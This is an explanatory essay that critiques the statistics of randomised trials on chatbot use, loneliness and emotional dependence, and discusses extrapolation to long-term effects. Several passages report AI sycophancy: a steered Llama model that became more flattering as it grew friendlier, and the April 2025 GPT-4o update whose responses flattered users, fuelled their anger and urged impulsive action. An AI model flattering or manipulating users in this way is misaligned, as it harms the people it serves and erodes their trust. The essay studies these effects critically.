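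A score from the end of the first week is a post-treatment variable, because the assigned chatbot has had seven days to affect it. Suppose everyone would have scored 1.5 for dependence on the first day. The engaging voice raises this to 1.8 within a week, text leaves it at 1.5, and nothing changes after that. At the end of the month, the voice group is 0.3 points more dependent because of the voice. But a researcher who compares people with equal scores after the first week will find no difference between the groups.

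Comparing the final scores without adjusting for the first week would keep the effect. This comparison is fair because participants were randomly assigned, but it is less precise because people differ a lot in how dependent they tend to become on anything.

So for these two outcomes, an analysis that adjusts for the week-one score can only show whether the conditions changed people differently in the last three weeks. This matters for studying long-term effects because attachment may well grow fastest when a chatbot is new.

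### Prescribed topics and many tests

The researchers assigned topics to people in the personal and non-personal groups, so chance decided who discussed personal matters. This is a big advantage over conversation logs, where people who discuss their troubles with a chatbot have chosen to do so. The disadvantage is that the trial covers only assigned conversations in these groups, and a person who describes a difficult memory because it is the day's topic may react differently from someone who brings it up at two in the morning because she can't sleep.

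The five-minute daily minimum is also artificial. Without it, some participants would have stopped after three days, and others might never have opened ChatGPT for company. The effect on people who seek out a chatbot for comfort could be larger or smaller than the effect on people who were asked to use one. The open-ended condition only partly addresses this, because its participants had the same minimum.

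The March version also contained a great many comparisons. There are two comparisons between modes (each voice against text) and two between kinds of conversation (personal and non-personal against open-ended). With four outcomes, that makes 16 tests. If the researchers also ask whether each difference depends on minutes of use, there are 32. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual threshold of 0.05 would be:

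1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

A lonely person tends to score badly on several outcomes, so the tests aren't independent and 81 per cent is only a rough guide. Even so, a few significant results among so many tests are weak evidence, particularly if they don't fit a predicted pattern.

One of the March results was that non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. There was no obvious reason to expect this. The result also depends on grouping people by how much they used the chatbot, so it has the same problem as comparing people who used it for equal amounts of time. Somebody who spends 20 minutes a day on impersonal topics that a researcher picked may be a different sort of person from somebody who spends 20 minutes a day talking about whatever she likes.

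The researchers also ran what they called an exploratory analysis of participants' traits and attitudes. In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report that people who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. Because the researchers did not assign trust at random, this finding can't show whether trust led to dependence or the reverse.

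### From heavier use to headlines

The result that held in both versions is that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. In March, Fang and colleagues reported that higher daily use was associated with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and with less socialising, across all modes and kinds of conversation.

Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how many minutes they spent using ChatGPT, so self-selection can explain this finding. The trial still improves on a survey of heavy users because the researchers recorded use instead of asking people to remember it.

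It might seem better to analyse how much each person's loneliness changed, instead of the final score. In fact it makes no difference if the equation still includes the starting score:

- final score = a + r × starting score + b × minutes
- final score − starting score = a + (r − 1) × starting score + b × minutes

The second line is the first with the starting score subtracted from both sides, so b, the estimate for minutes, is the same in both. Leaving out the starting score would change b, but it would bring back regression to the mean. If the loneliest people are the heaviest users, that would make heavy use look better than it is.

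Some press coverage presented this association as cause and effect. The clearest example is Tech.co's *Study Finds ChatGPT Is Addictive*. The article describes a "correlation" between longer daily use and worse outcomes, and says that a subset of users had become emotionally reliant on the chatbot. Neither justifies the headline, which would require at least evidence that using ChatGPT caused the dependence.

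*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* is more careful in its text than in its title. It says that using ChatGPT was associated with reduced loneliness, but everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers had no non-users to compare them with. They observed only that loneliness fell over the four weeks. The article does acknowledge the missing comparison group.

*OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, a news article on the MIT Media Lab's website, reports that the researchers were "wary of people using the findings to conclude" that more use of the chatbot is necessarily harmful. The article also describes the link cautiously, saying that higher use "may correspond with" more loneliness.

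Journalists are only partly to blame, though. Tech.co took one of its claims from a summary of the research, which said that "non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence". Fang and colleagues themselves wrote in the discussion section of the March paper that extended daily use "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes". "Increase" and "reinforce" are causal words, and a reader who saw them first could easily miss the cautions elsewhere in the paper.

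### Results that rest on random assignment

The clearest result is that people assigned to voice used the chatbot for longer. Because the modes were assigned at random, differences in who prefers voice can't explain this. Some of the gap between text and voice may come from the rules of thumb used to estimate time spent on text. Those rules don't affect the gap between the two voices, 0.6 minutes a day, which suggests that a more expressive voice keeps people talking a little longer. According to the revised abstract, the conversations also differed between conditions.

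For the four wellbeing outcomes, the trial found no significant differences between the conditions. How much this rules out depends on the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. For two equal groups of n people, with the usual threshold of 0.05 and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, it is about:

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

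If the three modes had about 327 people each, the smallest difference between modes that the trial could reliably detect is 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for starting scores makes a trial more sensitive. If starting scores account for three-quarters of the variation in final scores, which is plausible for loneliness over a single month, the smallest detectable difference falls to 0.11 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points, that is about 0.07 points on the loneliness scale.

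So over four weeks, at these low levels of use, voice probably didn't make people much more or less lonely on average than text did. A smaller average difference is still possible, and so is a large effect on a few people, which would barely change the average.

These calculations assume that the groups are still comparable among the 981 people in the analysis, which is uncertain. The study enrolled 2,539 people, so more than 60 per cent are missing from the results, and the researchers excluded some of them based on what they did after being assigned to a condition. Suppose that the 327 people left in the text group average 2.2 for loneliness, and that the group also lost 30 people who would have averaged 3.2, while the voice groups lost nobody like them. Including those 30 would raise the text group's average by about 0.08, to about 2.28. That increase is as large as the effects the trial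 could detect.

Because the trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, and voice made them chat for longer, it also offers a rough test of whether longer use does harm. The engaging voice group chatted for 1.81 minutes a day more than the text group. If each extra minute a day caused a 0.05-point rise in loneliness, the voice group should have ended up about 0.09 points lonelier. On the assumptions above, the trial would usually have detected a difference of that size, but the revised abstract reports no significant effect.

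This is weak evidence against the idea that time spent with the chatbot itself made people lonelier. It is weak because a pleasant voice might comfort people enough to cancel out any harm from the longer conversations, and because the real gap in minutes may have been smaller than the recorded one. A better test would randomly assign some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty.

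## What do trials with stronger comparisons add?

Everyone in the four-week ChatGPT trial used ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't show whether using it made people lonelier. Other researchers have compared a chatbot with a different activity, a different chatbot, or no chatbot, and they can answer a different question with each comparison.

### Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to chat by text with Replika or to play Wordle, Connections and a small crossword on the *New York Times* app or website. Both groups were to spend at least ten minutes a day on their task for 21 days.

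Word games are a sensible comparison because both tasks involve typing words alone at a screen and both services offer something new each day. The two groups also answered the same questionnaires and had the same interviews with a researcher, so screen time or a researcher's attention can't explain a difference between them. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots to prove they had done the task, and on average they did it on 6.6 days a week. The analysis covers the 155 who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with word games.

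At the end, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a score based on 18 questions about friends, family and belonging. They differed temporarily in how much they wanted company. After one week, the Replika group averaged 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the word-game group averaged 1.46. The gap was about the same after two weeks, but by day 21 the groups did not differ significantly.

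Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a rise in the Replika group's desire to connect. The gap alone doesn't show a rise, because an hour or so of puzzles a week might have distracted the other group from wanting company. Any activity used as a comparison can have effects of its own. Guingrich and Graziano also tested five outcomes at three or four surveys each, for 18 comparisons in all, so a difference that came and went could be chance.

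Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the Replika group, 14 (22 per cent) had carried on with their task after the trial ended, compared with 40 (62 per cent) in the word-game group. At the time of the survey, six people were still using Replika and 26 were still playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* says this result complicates the idea that companion chatbots are inherently addictive, and it does, at least for people whom researchers pay to try Replika. But daily word puzzles are unusually good at keeping people playing, and a chatbot could be habit-forming for a few people even if most stop using it sooner than they would stop playing a word game.

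### A mediation result without the protection of chance

Guingrich and Graziano think that the lack of an overall effect hides a more complicated story. In the Replika group, people who wanted company on day 1 later rated the chatbot as more humanlike, for example by agreeing that it could feel love or pain. People who rated it as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their social lives more. The researchers combined these links in a mediation model:

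indirect link = 0.54 (wanting company → seeing Replika as humanlike) × 0.30 (seeing it as humanlike → reported social impact) ≈ 0.16

The indirect link was statistically significant, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.03 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that seeing the chatbot as humanlike is a key way it affects people's relationships.

This result comes from a randomised trial, but random assignment only determined who got Replika. The model compares people within the Replika group by their desire for company and how humanlike they found Replika, neither of which was randomised. The analysis is therefore in effect a survey of 78 Replika users, with the usual problems of confounding and reverse causation. For example, someone who enjoyed the chats may give generous answers to both sets of questions.

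The measure of social impact makes this more likely. Participants rated how harmful or helpful their task had been for their social interactions and relationships, and their score was how far their answers were from the neutral midpoint. A person who tends to pick the ends of a scale will therefore get a high score whatever happened to her friendships.

The word-game group gives a further reason for doubt. Some of its members saw the games as somewhat humanlike, and they also reported more social impact. The link was 0.31, almost the same as the 0.30 for Replika. Seeing a word game as humanlike is unlikely to change how people get on with their families, so the link probably arises because some people give higher answers to both kinds of question. In the Replika group, humanlike ratings were also unrelated to scores on the separate social health scale.

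Only the first link in the model looks specific to the chatbot. Wanting company predicted seeing Replika as humanlike (0.54) much better than it predicted seeing word games that way (0.08). But to find out whether a more humanlike chatbot affects people differently, researchers would have to randomly assign people to more or less humanlike versions.

### Five strengths of friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. The chatbot did this by joking, claiming feelings and experiences of its own, and showing interest in the user's life.

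A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of layers before choosing the next word. Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one reserved. They then used a training procedure to find a single list of numbers, a steering vector. Adding it to the activations at one layer made the relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made the reserved ones more likely. The strength of the effect depends on a multiplier, λ:

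new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

For example, if one activation is 2.0 and the matching number in the vector is 0.4, then λ = 0.5 changes the activation to 2.2 and λ = −1 changes it to 1.6. The trial used five values of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual.

The researchers steered the model rather than giving it written instructions to be warm or reserved, because users can override such instructions by asking for different behavior. In tests with simulated requests such as "act more like a tool", models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, even when steered more strongly than in the trial.

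Steering the model to be friendlier also made it more sycophantic, however. It scored 37 per cent on sycophancy tests at λ = −1.5 and 89 per cent at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but its results still can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of flattery.

The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned which strength each person got, whether the conversations were about emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier ones. About 400 people were assigned to each strength. Of the 2,028 recruits, 1,820 finished the study, and dropout was similar across conditions.

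### More attachment, the same emotional health

Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" from 0 to 100. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress, which is a strong name for it. Over the month, ratings averaged 6.04 points higher with the relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) than with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). Participants' ratings of how well they felt understood were also 10.34 points higher with the relationship-seeking models. Attachment was highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1, so intense friendliness seems to have put people off.

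Because the strengths were assigned at random, differences between participants don't explain these results. The chatbot's behaviour led people to report feeling more attached.

Participants' behaviour at the end fits this less well. The researchers told them that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and on average the relationship-seeking models did not get significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones.

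Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of dependence in individuals by estimating how each person's liking for the chatbot and separation distress changed over time. They counted a person as showing a dependence pattern if liking fell while distress rose. About 23 per cent of people showed it. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will show the pattern. This is an increase of roughly four percentage points, from about 21 to 25 per cent.

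"Dependence" here means only that a person's liking trends down while their distress trends up, however slightly. Someone whose liking fell from 80 to 79 while their distress rose from 10 to 12 would count. The estimate is also uncertain. The p-value was 0.025 in a one-sided test, which considers only an increase, and an ordinary 95 per cent interval would run from about zero to nine percentage points. The evidence is stronger for people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model. They had one extra case of dependence for every 11 people, compared with people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding model (p = 0.002).

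More attachment did not come with better or worse emotional health, a score that combined questions about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was −0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which covered loneliness and social connections, it was 0.04 (interval −0.02 to 0.10).

Kirk and colleagues write in their abstract that four weeks of AI use "conferred no discernible benefit to psychosocial health". The randomised comparison can't support a claim that broad because everyone in it used a chatbot, as in the ChatGPT trial.

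To estimate the effect of a month of use, the researchers compared the month-long users with 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool who, in a separate study, had one session with the chatbot and then no more for a month. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, and those who sign up for 20 appointments in a month may have more free time, or need the money more, than those who sign up for one. The emotional health of people who had emotional conversations all month was about the same as in the single-session group (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.07). People who had political conversations did better than the single-session group, but that result may contain a misprint, because its printed interval is far from centred on the estimate and this kind of analysis normally produces a centred one.

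In the randomised comparison between topics, emotional health was slightly worse with emotional conversations than with political ones (−0.06 standard deviations, interval −0.11 to −0.01). Either the emotional conversations did a little harm or the political ones did a little good, and finding out which would require a comparison group that had no conversations.

### Giving people a chatbot, or taking it away

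In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 US students either to use Flourish, a wellbeing app built around a chatbot, or to wait without it. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the waiting group, by 0.33 standard deviations. Loneliness fell in both groups during the term, slightly faster with the app. Without the waiting group, the researchers might have attributed the whole drop to the app. They found no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

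A comparison with a waiting group tests the effect of the whole app. Flourish also offers journaling, breathing exercises, badges and suggestions for contacting other people, so the chatbot may account for little of the benefit. The students in the app group also knew that they had received what the researchers called a "science-based well-being app", which could have made them report feeling better. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Two of them work for the company that makes Flourish and a third holds shares in it, though colleagues without such ties collected the data. The results for loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing all have p-values between 0.03 and 0.05, which is weak evidence for each.

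For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK, all of whom talked to an AI. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75 per cent later reported following its advice, though that includes anyone who would have done what it suggested anyway. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* puts the follow-up at two weeks and the figure for high-stakes advice at 60 per cent. According to the paper's abstract, the advice had no lasting effect on wellbeing compared with casual conversations. This is evidence that asking for advice does people no more good than chatting about something else, but the trial can't show whether either does any good, because everyone in it talked to an AI.

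A trial can compare one AI both with another AI and with no AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. *Tailored to you* cites the trial as evidence that AI can lower people's satisfaction with human interaction. Comparing the sycophantic AI with the neutral one isolates the effect of sycophancy, but comparing it with no AI also includes any effect of repeatedly discussing one's problems, because the no-AI group had no task between the first and last surveys. Writing about personal problems in a notebook 12 times might also make other people seem more tiring.

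The no-AI group also lost fewer of its members, 10 per cent compared with 15.7 per cent in the AI groups. The researchers report no significant difference in dropout, but their figures (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36) fit a test that compared only three groups, presumably the three with an AI. If all four groups were about the same size, the gap between the AI groups and the no-AI group is larger than chance would usually produce.

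Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block the assistants in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). The 14-day group also reported meeting more people in person, but their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had taken their questions to friends, relatives or colleagues instead.

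Of these trials, this one comes closest to testing whether everyday chatbot use makes people lonelier. It measures the effect of stopping, which can differ from the effect of never having started. Missing the chatbot can't explain the result, because that should make people feel lonelier, and these people felt less lonely. Their expectations might explain it, since someone who knows she has given up AI for two weeks may make a point of calling her friends. Zhao and colleagues also estimate that more time spent socialising explains part of the fall in loneliness, but this is another mediation analysis, and they did not randomly assign how much people socialised.

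Unequal dropout could also have biased the result, because 86 per cent of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group. The bonuses may be why, since people could earn $80 for staying off AI for 14 days and $5.71 for one day. If the extra people missing from the one-day group had become less lonely than those who stayed, their absence could account for part of the effect. To account for all of it, the two sets of people would have had to differ by about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a lot. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar estimates, but this corrects only for differences they had measured.

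Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. It also reported using AI less than the other group, so the effect may have lasted because people had not fully gone back to their old habits.

### What a null result excludes

A trial can find no significant effect because the effect is tiny or because the trial was too small to detect it. Calculating the minimum detectable effect, which is 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations with n people in each group, helps to distinguish the two. This is about 0.41 standard deviations for 183 people in two equal groups, and 0.45 for the 155 people Guingrich and Graziano analysed. Adjusting for people's starting scores would have made the trial more sensitive, but the researchers compared the groups separately at each survey.

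So their result is evidence against a large average effect of Replika on loneliness, but it provides little evidence about a small one. If the true effect were 0.10 standard deviations, as Zhao and colleagues estimated, a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in ten.

Kirk and colleagues' null result is much more informative. Its interval, from −0.05 to 0.05, makes an average difference of more than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction unlikely. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, 0.05 standard deviations is one point. The interval implies a standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the estimate, of about 0.05/1.96 ≈ 0.026. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.07 standard deviations.

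The table gives rough figures for the trials that reported enough data to calculate them. The calculation for Kirk and colleagues is the one above. The calculation for Zhao and colleagues starts from their estimate and p-value, and the calculations for the other three trials start from the number of people in each group.

| Trial | Comparison | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
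| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 0.45 |
| Cachia and colleagues | Wellbeing app or waiting | 0.30 |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Any two of its four groups, before dropout | 0.21 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | 0.13 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding model | 0.07 |

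The most precise trial compared two kinds of chatbot, so it estimated the effect of a chatbot's manner. The effect of using a chatbot at all is known less precisely and could be larger.

The figures in the table also matter for statistically significant results. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of size 0.3, but the effect they found was 0.10, below even the 0.13 in the table. When a true effect is that hard to detect, a trial tends to reach significance only when chance has made the effect look bigger. Their estimate is therefore more likely to overstate the effect than to understate it. Its interval runs from about −0.19 to −0.01.

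### Rare harms and the people who aren't there

Kirk and colleagues' interval is narrow, but it doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people. If a relationship-seeking model lowered emotional health by two standard deviations in one person in 50 and had no effect on anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.04 standard deviations.

Researchers can count cases of serious harm instead, but finding none is less reassuring than it sounds. If each person has a probability p of coming to harm, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 people and a true rate of 3 in 1,000, this is:

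0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A trial of 1,000 people with no cases is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a rate as high as about 3 in 1,000. For a chatbot with ten million users, that would be 30,000 people. In general, if a trial of n people has no cases, the highest compatible rate is about 3/n.

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had a "Report Harm" button in every conversation and used it only to report technical problems. Even if none of the roughly 2,000 participants came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.5 in 1,000. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of a delusion is also unlikely to report it as harm.

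If cases occur, researchers need to know whether there are more than there would have been without the chatbot. To detect a doubling from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, they would usually need about 23,500 people in each group, far more than in any trial described here.

Making a trial bigger doesn't help it detect harm if the people at risk are not in it. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, and a chatbot seriously harms one in ten of them and nobody else, the rate of harm among all users is 2 in 1,000. A trial that leaves out the vulnerable users will find no harm, even with a million participants.

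Some trials deliberately exclude vulnerable people, because it would be wrong to give someone in a mental health crisis a chatbot that might make things worse. Others exclude them unintentionally through ordinary entry rules. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and 1,250 met their criteria, one of which was being willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The people most dependent on ChatGPT might refuse. Kirk and colleagues' sample matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but a person has to be fairly well organised to keep an appointment every weekday for a month. Cachia and colleagues found that their app had no effect on depression or anxiety, and suggest this was partly because their students were not a clinical group.

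Looking at vulnerable people within an ordinary trial only partly solves the problem. Guingrich and Graziano divided their 78 Replika users into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people, based on loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar measures. The two groups did not differ significantly in reported social impact, but with so few people, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.65 standard deviations. To estimate Replika's effect on vulnerable people, the researchers would also have had to compare those 31 with similarly vulnerable people who played word games, rather than with less vulnerable Replika users.

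A trial that reduces chatbot use may be easier to justify for people at risk than one that introduces it. Researchers could recruit people who already talk to a companion chatbot for hours a day and randomly assign some of them to cut down, with a clinician monitoring them in case cutting down makes them worse. Researchers would learn nothing about people who refuse to cut down.

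## Can a month of data predict a year of use?

Most of the trials so far lasted between two and six weeks, but many people use chatbots for years. *Living with AI Companions* followed users for a year but didn't randomly assign their use. Researchers who want to know what a year of use causes therefore have to extrapolate from shorter trials, and one month of data can support very different predictions.

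### One trend extended in two ways

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated how engaging they found the chatbot, from 0 to 100, after every conversation. Relationship-seeking models scored 11 points higher than relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. People found the relationship-seeking models less engaging over time (down 0.17 points a session) and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging (up 0.19), so the gap shrank by 0.36 points a session.

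Kirk and colleagues don't project the gap beyond the end of the trial, but two simple calculations from their figures show how differently it could develop:

- If the gap keeps shrinking by the same number of points, it is 11 − 0.36 × (n − 1) at session n.
- If it keeps shrinking by the same proportion, about 5 per cent a session, it is 11 × (4/11)^((n − 1)/19).

| Session | Same number of points | Same proportion |
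|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| 20 (end of the trial) | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 40 | −3.0 | 1.4 |
| 60 | −10.2 | 0.5 |

Someone who has one conversation every weekday reaches session 60 at the end of the twelfth week. By then, people in the first projection clearly prefer the reserved chatbot, and people in the second have almost no preference. Within the trial, the two projections are never more than a point apart. The gap might also have dropped early and settled at about 4 points, leaving the friendly chatbot with a small lead.

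We can't settle this from the published slopes, because the researchers' statistical model assumed that ratings change in a straight line. The 11 and the 4 appear to come from that model too. Fitting curves to the 37,556 individual ratings might rule out some possibilities, but curves that agree for 20 sessions can still diverge later. A straight line would put the gap at −82 points by session 260, after a year of weekdays, so the trend must bend eventually, but the first month of data doesn't show when.

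Early results can be misleading. At the first session, people who discussed emotional matters found the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed politics did. This advantage fell by 0.22 points a session. At that rate, the politics group would find the chatbot about 1.6 points more engaging by session 20, a reversal that a one-session study would miss.

Attachment is even harder to extrapolate. Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by an average of 1.92 points a week on a 100-point scale. At that pace, it would rise another 92 points over the rest of the year. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and extending the trend would mean assuming that they would react that way every week.

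### Effects that fade, grow or start late

A new chatbot can be exciting because it is new, but this early effect fades through habituation, the weakening of a response with repeated exposure. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the friendlier models' appeal faded in this way, but their perceived helpfulness relative to the reserved models did not.

Other effects grow. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* describes an 18-day field experiment with a chatbot that had a more relational persona. The paper (2026) reports how much the persona increased three measures of use:

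| Increase in | Days 1–6 | Days 7–12 | Days 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | 3.4% | 25.4% | 30.4% |
| Rounds of chat | 16.2% | 56.0% | 47.9% |
| Total time | 9.3% | 6.4% | 2.6% |

After six days, the persona seemed to make people stay longer without bringing them back much more often. After 18 days, it seemed to bring them back more often without making them stay much longer. The growth in sessions is only weakly significant, but the table gives a reason not to correct every early result downwards for novelty.

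Some harms may begin only after another event in the user's life, such as a bereavement or a divorce. Suppose a chatbot is harmless until its user has such a crisis, and then makes her 0.5 standard deviations lonelier than she would have been without it. If 2 per cent of users have a crisis each month, the average effect after one month is 0.01 standard deviations, too small for even Kirk and colleagues' trial to detect. After a year, 21.5 per cent have had at least one crisis, and if the harm lasts, the average effect is about 0.11 standard deviations.

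Harm could also require a certain amount of use. The average participant in the trial by Fang and colleagues used a chatbot for just over five minutes a day. At that rate, a problem that appears only after 50 hours of use would take about a year and a half to appear.

### When the same answer means something else

Loneliness questionnaires often ask how often people feel that they lack companionship. In January, Ana answers with her friends in mind. By December, she may count her chatbot as a companion and report less loneliness, although she sees her friends no more than before. Or she may report more loneliness because a year with a chatbot that is always available has made her expect more of her friends. Psychologists call such a change in standards response shift. Random assignment doesn't remove it, because the chatbot changes the standards of only one group.

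Kirk and colleagues did not test for response shift, but they found changes that could produce it. People with relationship-seeking models placed their chatbot 14.48 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and rated AI as seeming 11.01 points more conscious. Someone who has started to see the chatbot as a friend may mean something different than before when she agrees that it "really understands" her. Views of the chatbot as a tool or a friend formed within the first week and then changed little, so if standards change along with them, a baseline taken after a week would be too late.

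Researchers can reduce the problem of changing standards by asking participants for counts, such as how many dinners they ate alone last week. These depend less on a person's standards than ratings of loneliness do. Researchers can also describe an invented person in a few lines and ask participants at the start and end of the study how lonely that person is. If participants rate the same description differently the second time, their standards have probably changed.

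### Changing models and changing comparison groups

A year-long trial of a commercial chatbot usually can't keep participants on the same model, the way a drug trial can keep them on the same pill, because the company keeps replacing the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. A trial of GPT-4o over that year would have estimated the combined effect of a series of models. If participants had become lonelier in month seven, the cause might have been seven months of use or the latest update.

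Researchers can avoid this by running a model themselves, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama. But after a year of data collection and some months of analysis, their results would be about a model that few people still use.

The comparison group changes too. In Kirk and colleagues' sample of UK adults, 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before the trial. Researchers can ask a comparison group to avoid chatbots for a month, but over a year many people will start using them anyway. If use has the same effect on everyone:

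difference between groups = effect of use × (share using in the chatbot group − share using in the comparison group)

Suppose that using a chatbot makes people 0.10 standard deviations lonelier. If 90 per cent of the chatbot group and 30 per cent of the comparison group use one, the groups' average loneliness differs by 0.06 standard deviations. If the comparison group's share rises to 70 per cent by the end of the year, the difference falls to 0.02. The effect would seem to be fading even though it had not changed, and detecting the smaller difference would take nine times as many people.

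A chatbot can also affect people who don't use it. If Ana talks to hers instead of phoning her sister, her sister loses a conversation too. If Ana is in the chatbot group and her sister is in the comparison group, both may become lonelier, and the trial may find no difference. Effects on norms are even harder to detect, because if people in general come to expect less of their friends, both groups will be affected.

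*Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare trial, used a design that can detect some of this spillover. The researchers randomly assigned 117 physicians to see some patients with access to a chatbot and 62 to see only patients without it. They then randomly assigned which of the 117 physicians' patients got access. This design lets researchers compare patients without access across the two groups of physicians. If their care differs on average, the chatbot has probably changed how physicians treat everybody. Loneliness researchers could do something similar with student residences, offering a chatbot to half the students in some buildings and to nobody in others. That would capture effects on neighbours, but not on a whole country's habits.

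### An update that users liked

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that early signals can mislead even a developer with plenty of data. In April 2025, the company released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Its responses flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Offline evaluations, which score a model's behaviour without exposing it to the public, generally looked good. Small A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results, suggested that the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the positive results.

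The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see problems with the model's behavior and changed its instructions. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It later added that training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

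The length of testing probably explains less of the failure than what was measured. The problem was obvious within days, so a test of a few days could have caught it with the right measure, while a year-long test that counted only thumbs-up ratings might have missed it. Because the update was withdrawn so quickly, the episode provides no evidence about how a year of using a sycophantic chatbot affects a person.

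OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help, but a person can be satisfied with a chatbot for years while it gradually replaces her friends.

### Early measures as stand-ins for later ones

Researchers who can't wait a year can measure something early that predicts the later outcome, which statisticians call a surrogate. Suppose that people who spend one more evening a week with friends are 0.10 points less lonely a year later, and that a month-long trial finds that using a chatbot reduces the time people spend with friends by half an evening a week. The predicted effect after a year is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 points more loneliness.

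For this prediction to be right, the lost evenings must cause loneliness. If outgoing people have more evenings out and feel less lonely for other reasons, the 0.10 is too high. The chatbot must also affect later loneliness only through those evenings. If it also directly reduces loneliness by 0.08 points, the true effect is 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03, and the prediction has the wrong sign. Finally, an evening lost to a chatbot must increase loneliness as much as the lost evenings in the earlier data did. Someone who stays in because she is enjoying herself may feel less lonely than someone whose friends have moved away.

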